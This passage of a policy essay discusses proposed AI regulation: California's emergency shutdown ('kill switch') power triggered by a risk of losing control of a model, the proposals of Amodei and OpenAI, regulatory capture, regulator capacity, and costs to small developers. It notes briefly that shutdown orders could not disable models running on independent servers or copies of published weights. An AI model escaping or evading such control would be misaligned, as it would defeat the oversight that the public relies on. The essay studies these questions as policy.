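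The shutdown power, nicknamed the "kill switch", would have limits. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model before ordering a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed.

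A launch with too little testing would rarely meet that standard. In the invented case of the leaking model, reviewers thought that more tests would lower the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point, which is a good reason to wait but hardly proof of an imminent catastrophe. Another part of the plan would help more. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove they met the state's standards, and that a court could make that proof a condition of developing a model further. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas the engineers who opposed launching *Challenger* had to prove that it was unsafe.

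None of this was law in early December. Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted legislation, and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature was due back on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention the limit on AI research by AI in his statement. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgent law could take effect at once but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

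Dario Amodei made the broadest proposal on 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. Under it, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices, according to Mathur. Companies could not use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wanted states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours that companies should prove their safeguards at each level of capability before moving to the next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that they didn't describe any role for government or any penalty.

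### Would an outside veto resist the pressure?

The argument for giving a regulator a veto is that everyone inside a company, including the board, ultimately depends on its money. A regulator's staff would still get paid if the company failed, and a regulator should also consider the harm a release could do to everyone.

One objection to relying on a regulator is that companies would put pressure on it instead. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, then passed it. Experts also move between government and AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped to lead *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which SB 53 drew, and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Another contributor to the Carnegie report has joined OpenAI, and a third works for the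 California agency that receives the incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone changed a rule to favor a future employer, and a state that refused to hire or consult such people would have few experts left.

Khan is more worried about the regulator's methods. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its tests with the companies it evaluates, and an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. She suggests public consultation and written reasons for each change. That would be slow, but it would let outsiders see when a company had asked for an easier test.

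Capture can also come from the government. An administration that punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term could also use a power to block releases as punishment, or could approve a dangerous model that its military wanted. To prevent this, Anthropic proposes limiting the veto to four risks and requiring safeguards against political favouritism. A right to a quick court hearing would help a company that the government had blocked unfairly, but it wouldn't protect the public if the government approved a model it should have blocked, because the company would have no reason to sue.

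A regulator may also be short of staff. Suppose an agency has two testing teams, each review takes six weeks, and companies submit 24 models a year. The teams can finish about 17 reviews. If companies can release a model once the review deadline passes, as under OpenAI's plan, about seven models a year will go out without a completed review. If companies have to wait, about seven models a year will be added to a backlog, and some of them will be safe and useful.

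The choice between those rules also affects whether companies want a well-funded agency. A company in a hurry benefits from an underfunded agency if a missed deadline means approval, but has a reason to support a bigger one if it means delay. Something like the second case happened with medicines in the United States, where a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992, after years of slow reviews, the industry agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted target dates in return.

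The target dates may have created a new pressure. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so the finding isn't settled. But it suggests that even reviewers who can legally refuse approval, and whose salaries don't depend on any one company, may do worse work close to a deadline.

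The last objection is that strict rules favour large firms. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic's critics got some help in October, when a draft bill the company had promoted leaked and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it, including its terms on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly.

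Whatever Anthropic's motives, the cost of complying falls more heavily on smaller developers. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of yearly revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Khan calls such requirements a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. Regulators could solve most of this problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

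A regulator would find it harder to equalise the financial burden of a delay across developers. Anthropic could probably survive a six-month block on a new model, while a developer with two months of cash could not. A veto would therefore put some small companies out of business over models that later turned out to be safe, and investors who expected this would be less willing to fund such companies. But if the regulator exempted companies that couldn't afford to wait, the developers under the most financial pressure would get the weakest review.

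A veto also works better before a release than after it. Officials would find it hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers, according to California's report, as described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A shutdown order to the company would not disable other people's copies of published weights either.
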